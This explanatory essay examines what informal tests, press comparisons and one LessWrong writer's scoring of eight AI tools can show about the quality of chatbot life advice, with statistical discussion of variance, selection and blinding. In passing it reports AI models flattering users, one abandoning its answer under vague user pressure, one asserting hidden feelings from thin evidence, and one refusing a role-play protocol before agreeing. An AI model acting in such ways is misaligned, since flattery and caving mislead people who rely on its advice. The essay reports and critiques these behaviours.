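# Judging a Language Model's Advice from Examples: What Informal Tests Can and Cannot Show

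## What it means to judge advice from examples

A large language model is a program that writes text in reply to a request. Chatbots that run on these models, such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, now answer questions about jobs, money, health and relationships, as well as requests for facts or computer code. The prompt is the text a user gives the model, including any standing instructions. To find out whether the advice is any good, people commonly ask a few questions of their own and read the replies. This is an informal test, also called a vibe check or vibe-testing. It has no fixed procedure, and people judge the replies by reading them. A reply serves as a demonstration when someone shows it to others as evidence of how good or bad the model is.

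Many people have a stake in such judgments. In *Large Language Models in the UK*, Enock and Margetts (2026) surveyed 2,002 UK adults in December 2025. Of those who used chatbots at least weekly, 31% used them at least occasionally for personal and emotional support, which included help with important decisions. The respondents came from an online panel and are probably more comfortable with technology than the general public. But other surveys and usage data cited by Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) in *People readily follow personal advice from AI* also suggest that up to 20% of users regularly ask for personal advice.

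In an invented example, Ruth, a payroll clerk who dreads Mondays, asks a chatbot whether she should leave her job. It advises her not to resign yet, but first to save enough for six months of rent and food, ask her manager for different duties, and pick a date in the spring to decide. Ruth finds this sensible, and kinder than what her brother told her. She posts a screenshot with the caption "Better than any career coach", and several hundred strangers agree. They may be right, but that is harder to judge than whether a chatbot has answered a factual question correctly.

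### Why advice is hard to score

If Ruth had asked how many weeks' notice her contract requires, anyone with the contract could check the answer. Graders of factual answers mostly compare them with an answer key, but there is no key for whether Ruth should leave. Two careful friends who knew everything about her could disagree without either being mistaken, if one cared more about her security and the other about her health. For *Same Probabilities, Different Advice*, Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) assembled 240 scenarios of consequential decisions to test models. They acknowledge that most of these have no settled right answer, because the scenario does not specify what the person wants or how badly.

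A grader can replace the answer key with a rubric, a written list of criteria, often with points. But somebody has to choose the criteria, and people who disagree about what makes advice good will disagree about that choice too. Cahyono and Subramanian (2025), in *Can You Trust an LLM with Your Life-Changing Decision?*, put 100 questions about life decisions, a fifth of them about quitting a job, to five models from 2024 and 2025, since replaced by newer ones. They had a language model grade the replies (GPT-4o, itself one of the five). Their rubric, which drew on counselling psychology, rewarded open questions and penalised any reply that laid down a single correct course of action. Claude 3.5 Haiku came last, with a safety score of 90% overall and 81% on break-ups, and the researchers attributed this partly to its habit of telling people in clearly abusive relationships to leave. A grader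 who thinks someone in that position deserves a straight answer might have ranked the models differently. By the same rubric, a reply to Ruth consisting of six questions about her savings and her health would probably have scored higher than the one she posted.

The quality of advice also depends on facts about the person that the prompt may leave out. Waiting until spring is reasonable advice for a clerk with a dull job and bad advice for one whose manager harasses her. In *Safe for Whom?*, Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025) tried to measure how much this matters for questions about health and money. They collected replies from GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, all of which now have successors, to questions that anyone might ask. A judge model then rated the safety of each reply twice on a seven-point scale, once without any information about the user and once with a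 user profile written by people with experience in healthcare or financial advising.

When the judge model had no profile of the user, it scored the replies about 5, or "safe". When the profile described a user with several serious troubles at once, such as debt, isolation and chronic illness, the judge scored the same replies about 3, or "somewhat unsafe". For users with few troubles, the score held steady or rose a little. The researchers called the study exploratory and did not validate the judge model against human experts at any scale, so the exact sizes of these changes are uncertain. However, the drop for the most vulnerable users appeared with all three models and in both subjects. In a second study, the researchers added up to five facts about the user to the prompt, which narrowed the gap but did not close it. The strangers under Ruth's post are like the judge without a profile,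 because they see only a question and a reply and have to imagine the woman who asked.

The results of advice also take time to appear. If Ruth follows the advice, she will know in the spring whether she still dreads Mondays, and perhaps in five years whether staying helped her career. By then a new manager or a recession may have mattered more than anything the chatbot wrote. And however content or miserable she is after staying, she won't know whether she would have been happier in the other job. Researchers call what would have happened otherwise the counterfactual, and even a company with access to millions of conversations cannot observe it. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026), which draws on a sample of one million conversations with the company's chatbot from March and April 2026, acknowledges that transcripts cannot show whether Claude changed anyone's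 mind or whom people would otherwise have asked.

### Four claims in one screenshot

Ruth's readers could take her post as support for any of four claims:

1. The model can give good advice about leaving a job (possibility).
2. It usually does (frequency).
3. Its advice is better than some alternative (comparison).
4. People who ask it end up better off (benefit).

Evidence for one of these is not necessarily evidence for the next. A model could give good advice nine times in ten and leave people no better off, because they ignore it or would have done the same anyway. It could also give better advice than Ruth's brother and still give poor advice, if he is a bad adviser.

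Showing that a model can give good advice takes the least evidence. One good reply is enough, provided that it is genuine and that readers know which version of which model produced it, and when. Likewise, one terrible reply shows that the model can give terrible advice. But someone still has to judge whether the reply was good, and so far the only evidence is that Ruth liked it. Her approval is weak evidence because language models are prone to sycophancy, which means agreeing with or flattering the user beyond what the facts support. If Ruth was hoping for permission to stay, she would have liked a reply that gave it to her whether or not staying was wise.

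### One reply is one draw from many

Judging what a model usually advises takes more than the reply in the screenshot, which is only one of many the model could have written. A language model builds its reply in small pieces. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next piece, and the software typically picks among the likelier ones at random. A different pick near the start can change the rest of the reply. In *AI Financial Advice* (2026), researchers repeated identical requests for financial advice and converted each reply into figures. Most of the variation in the figures came from differences in the advice itself, and a smaller share came from the conversion. *Security and Privacy Prompts in the Wild* (2026) reports that a model can give high-quality replies to a question about online security and still be inconsistent from one run to the next.

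Rewording a prompt can change a model's verdict more often than rerunning it does. Zhang and colleagues asked GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 for a verdict of yes, no or uncertain on 32 decisions, varied the odds of success, and ran every prompt three times. When the prompt stayed the same, two verdicts disagreed in 7.1% of comparisons. The researchers also compared prompts that gave the same odds in different words, one as the chance of success and the other as the chance of failure. Ruth, for example, could say she has a 60% chance of finding a better job by summer or a 40% chance of not finding one. Verdicts on these pairs disagreed in 34.3% of comparisons. Most of the changes were into or out of "uncertain", and only about one pair in 200 flipped between yes and no.

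For someone in Ruth's position, 7% is probably a low estimate of the run-to-run variation, because the researchers used the setting that allows the least randomness and counted only three possible verdicts. Kempermann and colleagues chose a high setting to reproduce the variety a user might meet.

Consistency is appealing to measure because it needs no answer key. *Same Person, Different Advice* (2026), an audit of seven models, argues that a person whose circumstances and preferences have not changed should not receive very different advice, whatever the right advice may be. The same person may still describe herself differently on different days, and a model that follows her words closely will give her different advice as a result. Consistent advice can also be bad, since a model that told everybody to resign would pass a consistency test perfectly.

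Earlier turns in a conversation can also change a model's advice. In a worked example from Cahyono and Subramanian, the question was "Should I quit my job to protect my health?" and the model first chose "need more information". The user then claimed that most experts gave a different answer, without naming the experts or the answer, and invited the model to change its own. It switched to "yes". A screenshot of only the second reply would show a confident recommendation without the user's message that prompted it.

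A claim about frequency therefore needs many replies to many questions, preferably questions that resemble what people really ask. Anthropic found about 38,000 conversations in its sample in which people wanted to know what they should do in their own lives, and 26% of these concerned work and careers. A tester could draw on such a collection to see how a model usually handles questions like Ruth's. With enough replies, a tester can also see how often a model that can give good advice fails to do so. In *HelpBench* (2026), a test of advice on privacy, safety and security, the models could give high-quality advice on a variety of topics, yet one reply in ten contained something potentially problematic or even harmful. At that rate, a person who tried five questions would have a 59% chance of seeing no bad replies, assuming that replies fail independently.

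Reading more replies does not help if a reply's quality affects whether readers see it. The resulting distortion is called a selection effect, and it can arise at any stage of choosing the examples. Ruth may have asked three times and posted the reply she liked best. Forty other clerks may have received something bland and posted nothing. The website then moves popular posts to the top. The strangers who read these posts can end up with a flattering picture of the model even if everyone involved is honest.

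### Better than what, and better off

Ruth's caption compares the model's advice with a baseline, in her case a career coach. She could instead have chosen her brother, an evening of web searches or no advice at all, and that choice can determine the result before anyone reads the advice. The baseline should also fit the person. In Anthropic's sample, 22% of people mentioned that they had looked for support elsewhere, from family and friends to professionals and websites, while some told Claude that they were using AI because they could not reach or afford a professional. For people in that last group, whether the model beats a coach is irrelevant. Ruth never put her question to a coach, so she has no coach's answer to compare with the model's.

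Suppose Ruth goes back to her brother and gets his advice in writing. She still knows which text is his, and because they have been quarrelling, that could influence her rating. Blinding removes this influence by hiding the source of each piece of advice from the judge. A friend could retype both texts in the same layout and ask Ruth to rate them unlabelled. Zhang and colleagues blinded their three human raters, who knew neither which model had written a reply nor which way round the prompt had put the odds.

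Blinding leaves some problems in place. The chatbot wrote four hundred tidy words and her brother wrote two lines, so Ruth may be rewarding length. A difference of this kind, which could explain the result in place of the quality of the advice, is a confound. Comparisons between two versions of a model suffer from confounds as well. When Anthropic trained Claude Opus 4.7 to be less sycophantic about relationships, its rate of sycophancy in a stress test came out at half that of Opus 4.6. The company pointed out that many things change from one version to the next, and it did not claim to know how much of the improvement came from the new training. (It has since released newer versions of Opus.)

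Showing that advice benefited someone requires evidence of outcomes, meaning what happened to the person afterwards. Excellent advice does Ruth no good if she ignores it, and a reader's admiration for the text doesn't show how her life is going in the spring. *Same Person, Different Advice* observed recommendations but not outcomes, so it does not claim to have measured harm to clients.

Outcomes also need a comparison. Ruth may well feel better by April, but people tend to ask for advice when things are at their worst, and some bad patches pass without help. Comparing people who asked a chatbot with people who did not would add another confound because the two groups differ from the start. For instance, among the weekly users Enock and Margetts surveyed, younger people were more likely than older people to use chatbots for personal support, and women were more likely than men.

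A randomised trial deals with this by assigning people to groups by chance. Researchers could recruit several hundred people who are thinking of leaving their jobs and toss a coin for each to decide whether they use the chatbot or spend an hour with a friend, then ask everyone the same questions in the spring. A coin toss has no connection with age, savings or mood, so the two groups should be alike on average at the start. If they later differ by more than luck would explain, the researchers can attribute the gap to the difference in treatment. They would have learned this about the average person in the trial and one version of one model, but it would be as hard as before to say whether Ruth did well to stay.

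## How users and journalists test models informally

Hardly anyone runs a randomized trial with several hundred people to find out whether a chatbot is any good. Most people try it on a question or task of their own and see what they think. *From Feelings to Metrics* (Itzhak, Habba and colleagues, 2026) studied how people test chatbots this way, using a survey and a collection of published comparisons.

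The researchers advertised the survey to a technical audience on X and Reddit, and 51 volunteers answered. All but three were AI experts or had another technical background, such as engineering, and 92% used AI tools every day. Most (82%) had vibe-tested a model. The figure is probably lower for ordinary users, since people who volunteer for a survey about vibe-testing are likely to be interested in it. The survey also defined vibe-testing broadly enough to include noticing, even unconsciously, whether a model "feels" good to work with, which daily users probably can't avoid doing.

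The survey also asked about benchmarks, the standard sets of tasks on which developers publish scores. Among those who answered, 86% had come across a model that felt much better or worse than they expected from its scores. But half of them rated the overall match between their impressions and the scores five or six out of seven, so these surprises may be exceptions.

When they test a model, 73% try tasks from their own work and 65% compare replies from different models. Only 39% run the same prompt again to see whether the reply changes. Half improvise their questions each time, and 10% keep a consistent set. People who improvise may conclude that a newer model is better than an older one only because they asked it easier questions.

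For the second part of the study, the researchers collected 40 public comparisons, half of them YouTube reviews and the rest Reddit threads, blog posts and news articles. Each had to name a model, describe at least one thing the writer had asked it, and give an opinion of the reply. The researchers used two language models, which they had chosen by vibe-testing, to pick out the individual tests and suggest labels for what the writers cared about. They checked and corrected these, and compiled lists of their own. Because they searched for phrases such as "feels" and "works better for me", the collection can't be used to estimate how common personal judgments are in reviews generally. None of the 40 titles mentions advice about health, money or personal decisions.

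In both sources, people adapted the test to themselves by choosing what to ask and what to count as a good reply. One reviewer asked two models for an explanation that drew on cooking and would suit people without a technical background, then judged how intuitive and methodical the replies were. Another reviewer could use the same prompt, agree that both explanations were correct, and still prefer the other model.

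### An automated version

To test whether this tailoring changes which model wins, Itzhak and colleagues automated it. They start with a short description of a user, such as a student with little experience programming in Python who needs clear, well-explained code. A language model turns the description into a profile of how the user usually asks for things and how much each quality of a reply matters to them, on a scale from 1 to 5. For the beginner, clarity has a weight of 5 and fit with existing work a weight of 2.

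A model then rewrites tasks from a coding benchmark as this user might phrase them. One original task is a one-sentence request for a function that checks whether two numbers differ in exactly one binary digit. The beginner's version is a long paragraph that adds requests for readable code, an explanation before each block, a recap and a few small experiments to try.

Two models answer the same prompt, and software runs the benchmark's tests on their code. If only one solution works, the model that wrote it wins. Otherwise a judge model, instructed to take the user's point of view, picks the better reply on each quality, and the qualities' weights determine the overall winner. The judge compares every pair twice, in opposite orders, in case it favours whichever reply comes first.

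One test compared GPT-5.1, which OpenAI released in November 2025 and has since replaced, with GPT-OSS-20B, a weaker model that anyone can download. When the answers were judged for the beginner, GPT-5.1 won 3% of comparisons on the original prompts and 77% on prompts tailored to the beginner. As a control, the researchers reworded the original prompts without adding anything about the user, for instance by putting "Perform the following task:" in front. GPT-5.1 then won 6%, so rewording alone does not explain the reversal. For an advanced developer who wanted short answers, tailoring the prompts lowered GPT-5.1's win rate from 91% to 58%.

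The reason may be that the two models write differently. The researchers read the replies and found that GPT-5.1 tended to give a concise solution, while GPT-OSS-20B wrote long explanations, like a tutor. A judge reading on a beginner's behalf would prefer those explanations when the prompt asked only for code. When the prompt asked for explanations, GPT-5.1 presumably gave them too. Someone who types a bare question is therefore testing a model's default style, and might get a different style of answer by saying what they want.

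The size of the reversal is less certain. In a separate analysis, the researchers counted every task that both models had solved as a tie, and GPT-5.1's win rate for the beginner then rose only from 0.02 to 0.10. They take the remaining rise as a sign that tasks both models solved do not account for most of the effect. But 0.10 is far below 0.77, so most of the swing seems to come from the judges' preferences between two working solutions.

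Those judges were models, and two of the three were GPT-5.1 and GPT-OSS-20B themselves. Leaving these two out made little difference to the beginner's result (0.07 before tailoring and 0.72 after). As a check on the judges, six graduate students compared a small sample of replies without knowing which model had written them. On the original prompts, two students who saw the same pair agreed 94% of the time, and they mostly agreed with the judge models too. On the tailored prompts, they agreed with each other only 40% of the time. The researchers call this part inconclusive, since it covered only eight items and some students admitted to skimming the long replies. The judge models agreed with one another on all eight, but the researchers had selected items on which the judges tended to agree.

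The tasks all involved coding, and the users were mostly characters invented by the researchers, so the experiment is indirect evidence about advice at best. Itzhak and colleagues do not claim that it applies to subjects where correctness is hard to verify. People can at least run a program to see whether it works, but a judgment of replies to Ruth would depend entirely on the kind of preference that shifted so much in this experiment.

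The beginner's long paragraph and the original sentence were requests for the same function, but the details people add to a request for advice can change what they should be told. Two people who test the same pair of chatbots on their own problems are asking different questions, so both may be right even if they disagree about which chatbot is better.

### A press head-to-head

Journalists' comparisons reach far more readers than most users' do. In Tom's Guide's *I just gave ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude the same job interview*, the AI editor of the consumer technology site, Amanda Caswell, had three chatbots apply for a post as a programme manager. Her first prompt listed the requirements, including ten years of experience and a degree in computer science or engineering, and she had each chatbot write a cover letter. Six interview questions followed:

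- a complex project the candidate had managed from start to finish
- difficult clients, especially executives
- finding new sales while delivering current work
- setting priorities among competing projects
- working with data teams
- what distinguishes a great programme manager from a good one

Caswell was the only judge, and she knew which chatbot had written each response. She judged Gemini best on the cover letter and on the questions about priorities and data teams. Claude won the other four rounds, and ChatGPT won none. She chose Claude for the job, with Gemini a close second.

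Four to three is the narrowest possible result in seven rounds without a draw. If Claude and Gemini had been equally good and each round a coin toss, one of them would still have won at least four rounds, and a score of six to one or better would come up one time in eight. The article does not mention asking any question twice, so a second run might have produced a different winner.

Her standards also shifted from round to round. She marked Claude down for a verbose answer about priorities and a disproportionately long one about data teams, then praised the depth of its seven-point answer to the last question. In the fifth round she wrote that ChatGPT had been too simple "once again and per usual", which suggests that earlier answers affected how she read later ones. Hiding which model wrote each answer would have made that less likely.

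When Caswell asked the chatbots about a project they had managed, each made one up. ChatGPT's had finished two weeks early and 8% under budget, and Gemini's had a budget of $1.5 million. Caswell counted such figures in the chatbots' favour, which is reasonable in a game about who interviews best. But a reader who wants help with a real application needs advice on how to present what she has actually done.

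According to an editor's note, Caswell usually shows every response but here highlights only the winner of each round, for lack of space. Readers can see what she liked about a winning answer, but this selection prevents them from comparing it with the two it beat. Since ChatGPT never won, they have only her descriptions of its answers. The article text also omits the test date and the versions of the three chatbots, so readers cannot tell whether the version of Claude she chose is the one they would be using.

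Still, Caswell printed her questions and gave a reason for every verdict, which is more than Ruth's screenshot offers. A reader could put the same seven prompts to current chatbots in an afternoon. But on its own, the article shows little more than that chatbots can write interview answers that impress an experienced journalist.

### The case for informal tests

People who defend informal tests mostly start by pointing out what benchmarks leave out. In *Giving your AI a Job Interview*, published on One Useful Thing, the business school professor Ethan Mollick writes that the few robust benchmarks concentrate on mathematics, science, reasoning and coding, which leaves very few ways to measure business advice or empathy. People and companies also need to know which model suits their own purposes, and a general ranking may not show this. Mollick thinks that people who have worked with enough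 models can recognise differences between them that are hard to put into words. He also took a more systematic approach, putting the same business questions to models repeatedly.

The respondents to Itzhak and colleagues' survey had similar complaints. When asked what benchmarks fail to measure well, 61% chose fit with their own work and 41% chose style, tone or personality. Users are the best judges of both. If Ruth finds one chatbot's replies clear and another's patronising, no benchmark result can prove her wrong. A chatbot whose tone she can't stand will be no use to her, however good its advice.

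People also test models informally because it is fast. The engineer Olshansky, writing when GPT-4 and Llama 3 were current, called the vibe check the "good enough solution" and guessed that it accounted for 99% of the testing people did in practice. He had downloaded Llama 3, given it his usual instructions, played with it for a while and gone back to GPT-4. A formal evaluation would have taken much longer, and if his choice was wrong he could reverse it the next day. He accepted that leaderboards and careful measurements are useful, particularly for publication and automated testing at scale.

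The most developed defence of informal testing comes from van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues (2026). For *Results-Actionability Gap*, they interviewed 19 people who build products on language models, between February and May 2025. Twelve began with vibe checks, and one called them irreplaceable. The researchers agree that such checks are necessary, because the software's output varies and its important qualities are hard to define, and they reject the view that the practice is merely a failure of method.

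However, they are defending a first step. One interviewee turned what he liked and disliked in the replies into written criteria. Another used his first impressions to decide what to look for, then generated many replies with different prompts, models and settings, and had users rate them. A third, who was building a writing assistant, ran the same kind of prompt for a series of characters and scored each reply out of ten for how much it sounded like a real person. She still described her method as based on vibes, but she had the beginnings of a rubric and a fixed set of questions. Most teams had not got that far, and only three interviewees could explain at all clearly what their vibe checks consisted of.

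### The case against

*Why it takes months to tell if new AI models are good*, by the software engineer Sean Goedecke, argues that vibe checks are unreliable. Goedecke wrote it about three months after GPT-5 was released in August 2025. The first reactions to GPT-5 had been mostly negative, but he had come to prefer a version of it, GPT-5-Codex, for programming, and he wanted to know why that had taken him so long. He doesn't think benchmarks solve the problem, because AI companies have strong reasons to make their models do well on them.

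Goedecke writes that many people keep a few pet questions, often word puzzles that other models get wrong. But strong models sometimes fail a particular puzzle for no obvious reason, and the straightforward puzzles are now so easy that they no longer separate one model from another. Other people ask for a picture. The best-known example is the programmer Simon Willison's request for a pelican riding a bicycle. Goedecke asks which model is better if one puts the pelican's feet on the pedals and another includes the spokes.

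Willison always meant his pelican-drawing test as a joke, but for about a year and a half the more useful models did tend to draw better pelicans. Willison (2026) then reported in *Qwen3.6-35B-A3B on my laptop drew me a better pelican than Claude Opus* that a model small enough to run on his laptop had drawn a better pelican than Claude Opus 4.7 on 16 April 2026, the day both came out. It won again when he asked for a flamingo on a unicycle, but he very much doubts that it is the more useful model. A homemade test can evidently track quality for a long time and then stop, and Willison noticed only because he had other reasons to think Opus was stronger.

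Some people use no particular question and just form an impression. Goedecke allows that this might work, but thinks people could very easily fool themselves. The writer Thane Ruthenis, quoted in Willison (2025), suggests that a developer can make a model seem cleverer by giving it a more appealing personality. Ruthenis was at first impressed by the summaries from Deep Research, an AI research tool, because they were so pleasant to read, but later decided that most of them were poor.

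Goedecke also argues that a person may be unable to rank two models that both know more than she does. A weak chess player can tell that a program has gone from hopeless to unbeatable, but after that every program beats him, so he cannot see that they are still improving. People who ask for advice are often in the same position, since they ask because they are unsure what to do.

His own evidence is weaker than his argument. He concluded from using GPT-5 that it was better than its reception suggested, but his use was also an informal test, though a longer one. He was also judging a version for programmers, so the early users who disliked GPT-5 in conversation were not necessarily mistaken.

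He does trust one method, which is to give a model a problem he is already working on and compare its solution with his own. This is slow because he has to solve the problem himself before he can judge the model's solution. It would be even slower for advice, because Ruth would have to think through her decision without help before she could judge the chatbot's answer. She could at least ask about something she knows better than any reviewer does, as one writer did when he asked eight AI tools about his own life plans.

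## One writer's life plans put to eight AI tools

Jonah Wilberg's *AI for life strategy advice* appeared on LessWrong, a discussion forum about reasoning and AI, by 28 April 2026. Wilberg has a doctorate in philosophy and thinks good AI advice could make people wiser, including in their decisions about AI. To see how good the available tools were, he asked eight of them to improve his life plans and scored the results.

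He first had Claude help him draft a "life context" document from public information about himself. It included his age and relationship status, education, professional identities, intellectual commitments, and network of collaborators. He then spent about ten minutes sketching five current goals, among them his career, writing, and community-building, with a sentence or two on each. He gave every tool this material and the same request: "Please assess and comment on my current life goals, suggesting potential improvements."

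Wilberg wanted to know whether those goals were the right ones, not how to reach them, and he was looking for wisdom and virtue more than effectiveness. He scored each result from −5 (bad) to +5 (good) by how well it "landed" with him, especially whether it offered insight that could make him wiser. He describes the scores as qualitative and subjective.

*Jonah Wilberg on Wise Altruism* (Wigmore, 2025) introduces an earlier talk in which a Jonah Wilberg, apparently the same person, applied the cognitive science of wisdom to how to do good. He would therefore probably notice shallow advice that other people would accept. But someone with a different idea of wisdom might have scored the same replies differently.

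Three of the eight tools, Auren, Sybil and Wisethinking, were commercial products that offer general life guidance. The other five were set-ups of ChatGPT and Claude. Two of these used a long document, or protocol, that instructs a model to behave like Aiden Cinnamon Tea, a chatbot that had closed on 1 January 2026. The chatbot's makers wanted it to draw people away from the habit of optimising everything and towards being aware of their relationships and history.

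| Set-up | Score | Wilberg's main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 with the Aiden protocol | 4 | A lasting new view of how his goals connect |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 with a "teacher of wisdom" prompt | 2 | Suggested good goals that he had left out |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1 | Some searching questions |
| Wisethinking | 1 | Pointed questions, but within his own framing |
| ChatGPT (GPT-5.3) | 0 | Thorough, but nothing he had not already considered |
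| Sybil | 0 | Compliments and practical tips, no criticism |
| Auren | −2 | A hasty verdict with little justification |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 with the Aiden protocol | −2 | Confident claims about his hidden feelings |

Auren has two personalities, a warm one and a blunt one called Seren. Wilberg tried Seren first and got a short reply that mainly said he was pursuing too many goals. The warm personality gave him much the same answer. He did not think it was obviously wrong, but he objected that neither reply addressed whether his goals shared a principle or whether he lacked the time for them all. He gave a negative score because a person who believed such a reply might come to understand themselves less well.

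Sonnet 4.5 followed the protocol and first asked permission to question how Wilberg had framed his prompt. When he agreed, it told him that his goals were a defence against grief, that he wanted to make an impact through writing to avoid his father's fate, and that he had failed to mention the rage he must be feeling. It advised him to set no goals for six months. It based all this on about a page of text, and Wilberg found it presumptuous.

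Sonnet 4.6 at first refused to follow the same protocol, calling it self-contradictory. It agreed to play the part after Wilberg explained that the original chatbot no longer existed and that he wanted to experience the character for research. It described a pattern of restless exploration in his life that he recognised but had never put into words. They then discussed why he wanted his writing to have an impact, which changed his view of how his goals related to his deeper motives. Weeks later he still found this important, and he compared the conversation with the most useful ones he had had with therapists and coaches.

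### What differed besides the tools

The instructions differed between tools. Wilberg's Claude account had standing instructions to avoid undeserved praise and offer alternative framings, whereas he describes ChatGPT as "unprompted". Alternative framings were a large part of his scoring, so Claude had a hint that ChatGPT apparently lacked. The "teacher of wisdom" prompt was an even broader hint. Sybil lost marks for praising him and leaving his goals as they were, but it might have behaved differently with Claude's instructions.

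Wilberg also gave some tools more chances than others. Wisethinking lets users talk to simulated philosophers, and his first attempt gave him Sartre, whom he had never warmed to. He then tried its general chat, found it notably better, and gave Wisethinking a 1. If the quality of a tool's replies varies with a standard deviation of one point (roughly the typical distance of a score from the average), the better of two replies will score about half a point higher, on average, than a single reply. Wilberg also tried a ninth product, Tony Robbins AI, and got results similar to Sybil's, but left it out of the table.

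The top score was for a conversation, while most of the others seem to have been for a single reply. During that conversation Claude drifted out of character. When Wilberg pressed it, it wrote that it had slipped into "close intellectual conversation", which it called closer to its natural strengths. The protocol may therefore have contributed little to the score. Sonnet 4.6 might also have earned a 4 without the protocol if Wilberg had had an equally long conversation with it about the same things, but he does not report trying this.

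Wilberg was the only judge, and he knew which tool had written each reply. He had also read the products' advertising, and Sybil's promise of "the depths of spiritual knowledge" could have raised or lowered his expectations. After his bad experience with Sonnet 4.5, he discussed its reply with Claude, which replied that the argument was unfalsifiable because any objection would count as further evidence of defensiveness. The criticism is good, but a model from the same family as four of the tools helped him explain one of his lowest scores, and its agreement may have been sycophantic.

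Larger studies try to keep such influences out. In *When AI Gives Advice* (2025), for example, teachers, counsellors, fitness coaches and others who give advice in their work rated advice from chatbots and from Reddit without knowing its source.

Wilberg's only human baseline was his memory of therapists and coaches. He compared the best of several AI conversations with the best he could recall from an unstated number of human ones. Both may have been excellent but unusual. A typical hour with a coach might have scored 1 on his scale, or 3. He did not give any human adviser the context document and the five goals, so the table has no human scores.

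Another difficulty is that each score combined several qualities. Auren scored −2 because its reply might do harm, and ChatGPT scored 0 because its reply contained nothing new. Wilberg had already rejected or begun to act on each of ChatGPT's suggestions, but someone who had thought less about their life might have found the same reply useful. *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice* (2026) reports a study whose researchers registered their plan in advance and kept their criteria separate. They argue that combining the criteria would mean choosing a weight for each, which their plan had not done. Wilberg must have weighed novelty against harm in some way, but readers can't tell how.

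### A second score for GPT-5.3

In a comment under the post, a reader noted that Wilberg had left out Opus, Anthropic's larger model, and guessed that he had used GPT-5.3 without its thinking mode, in which the model works through a question before replying. The reader considered these models far smarter than any he had tested. Wilberg then tried them and gave Opus 4.6 a 1, Opus 4.7 a 2, and GPT-5.3 in thinking mode a 3. Opus 4.7 was released in mid-April, so he can't have tested it earlier than that. *April 2026 News* (2026), a Gwern.net newsletter, lists GPT-5.5 as new that month too, so the GPT he had tested was out of date within weeks. Anthropic and OpenAI have both released further models since.

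Wilberg did not think the new scores were a massive shift, because Sonnet 4.6 with the Aiden protocol still came first. But a score of 3 would put ChatGPT second in his table, above Claude with the wisdom prompt. A reader who had seen only the original table might have given up on ChatGPT because of a setting.

The three extra points could be due to thinking mode or to luck. A second pair of replies might have scored 2 without thinking mode and 1 with it. Wilberg's way of rating may also have changed, because by then he had read at least eight sets of comments on his goals and a commenter had just told him to expect something cleverer. One rating in each mode is not enough to tell how much each explanation contributed.

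### What single ratings can show

The same difficulty affects the whole table. The eight scores average 0.5, with a standard deviation of 2.0. The highest and lowest are 6 points apart on a scale that spans 10, which looks like a large difference between tools.

Suppose, though, that all eight set-ups were equally good, and that the scores differed only because of chance variation in the replies and changes in the reader's mood. If the scores followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2.0, the gap between the highest and lowest of the eight would average about 5.7 points, and the highest would average about 3.3. Wilberg's table is close to what he would expect if he had unknowingly rated the same tool eight times and his ratings varied this much.

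This calculation does not show that the differences are noise. The figure of 2.0 comes from the scores themselves, so using it assumes that chance produced all of their spread, which is the point in doubt. Eight tools of very different quality could produce the same table even if the quality of each tool's replies never varied. Whether the spread came from chance or from real differences, the range would be about three times the standard deviation, which is typical of eight numbers drawn from a bell curve.

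What the calculation does show is that the table fits both accounts. Statisticians would describe the problem in terms of variance, the square of the standard deviation, which here is 4. Part of it comes from lasting differences between tools, and part from variation within each tool, meaning that a second session would have earned a different score. If the two sources are unrelated, their variances add up:

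total variance (4) = variance between tools + variance within a tool

Each tool has one rating, so only the total is visible. A total of 4 could be 4 + 0, 0 + 4 or anything in between, and these splits would lead to very different conclusions.

If the variance within a tool is 1, the difference between two single ratings of the same tool will have a standard deviation of about 1.4 points. The one-point gap between Claude with and without the wisdom prompt would mean very little, while the six-point gap between the top and the bottom would be more than four standard deviations and very probably real. If the variance within a tool is 4, that standard deviation rises to 2.8, and even the six-point gap would be unremarkable, because it is the largest of the 28 gaps between eight scores.

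Wilberg could have checked whether the tools really differed by running three fresh sessions with each and scoring all 24 results. The spread within each set of three would have measured the variation within a tool, and any larger spread between the sets would have pointed to real differences. Researchers have repeated questions about money in this way. The closest thing to a repeat in the post is Auren, whose two personalities gave almost the same answer. This suggests that Auren's replies may be fairly stable, but it is only one pair of answers from one product.

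The test also relied on one person's judgment of one situation, which more sessions would not have changed. A tool might be good at life goals and bad at quarrels with relatives, or one rater might be harsher than another. In *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice*, many people rated advice on many situations. A statistical model then estimated how generous each rater was and how much each situation raised or lowered the ratings, which separated both from the effect of the advice's source. These effects can't be separated in Wilberg's eight numbers because they all come from the same rater and situation.

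The lack of repeats also weakens his broadest conclusion. He argues that because the commercial products did worse than "well-prompted" Claude, progress in the underlying models will probably matter more than the products companies build on top of them. The three products scored −2, 0 and 1, an average of −0.3. Claude scored −2, 2 and 4 with its three special prompts, an average of 1.3, but one of those set-ups tied for last place. Even if all three had beaten all three products, luck alone would separate the two groups that cleanly, in one direction or the other, one time in ten.

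Wilberg also does not say which models the products run on, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of product design from that of the underlying model. A prompt that makes Claude act as a teacher of wisdom is itself simple product design. Taken at face value, the scores for Sonnet 4.6 suggest that this kind of design matters a good deal, since changing the instructions raised the score from 1 to 2 or to 4.

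### What the post establishes

Wilberg's first conclusion is that at least some current tools can give wise guidance about life strategy. His evidence supports this as a claim about what is possible, though it shows only that the guidance worked for him. A conversation with Claude Sonnet 4.6 changed how he saw his goals, and he still valued it weeks later.

The writer can judge whether the description was useful to him better than he can judge whether it was true. A pattern of restless exploration probably fits many people who have five life goals at once, but describing it can still help someone who had not thought of it.

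His other lasting contribution is a list of faults. Readers can look for these in replies of their own without trusting his scores, because the faults are visible in the text:

- a confident diagnosis from thin evidence (Auren, and Sonnet 4.5 with the protocol)
- an argument that treats every objection as further proof (Sonnet 4.5 with the protocol)
- praise where the user had asked for improvements (Sybil)
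- acceptance of the user's goals as given (Wisethinking, and later the Opus models and GPT-5.3 in thinking mode)

The first is probably the most useful. If a chatbot told Ruth that her dread of Mondays was really unresolved anger at her mother, she could check what she had written about her mother in her prompt. If she had written nothing, she would have good reason to ignore the diagnosis, even if it moved her. The last is a fault only for some people. Wilberg wanted a tool to question his goals, but someone who has settled on a goal and wants help with it would rate the same reply higher.

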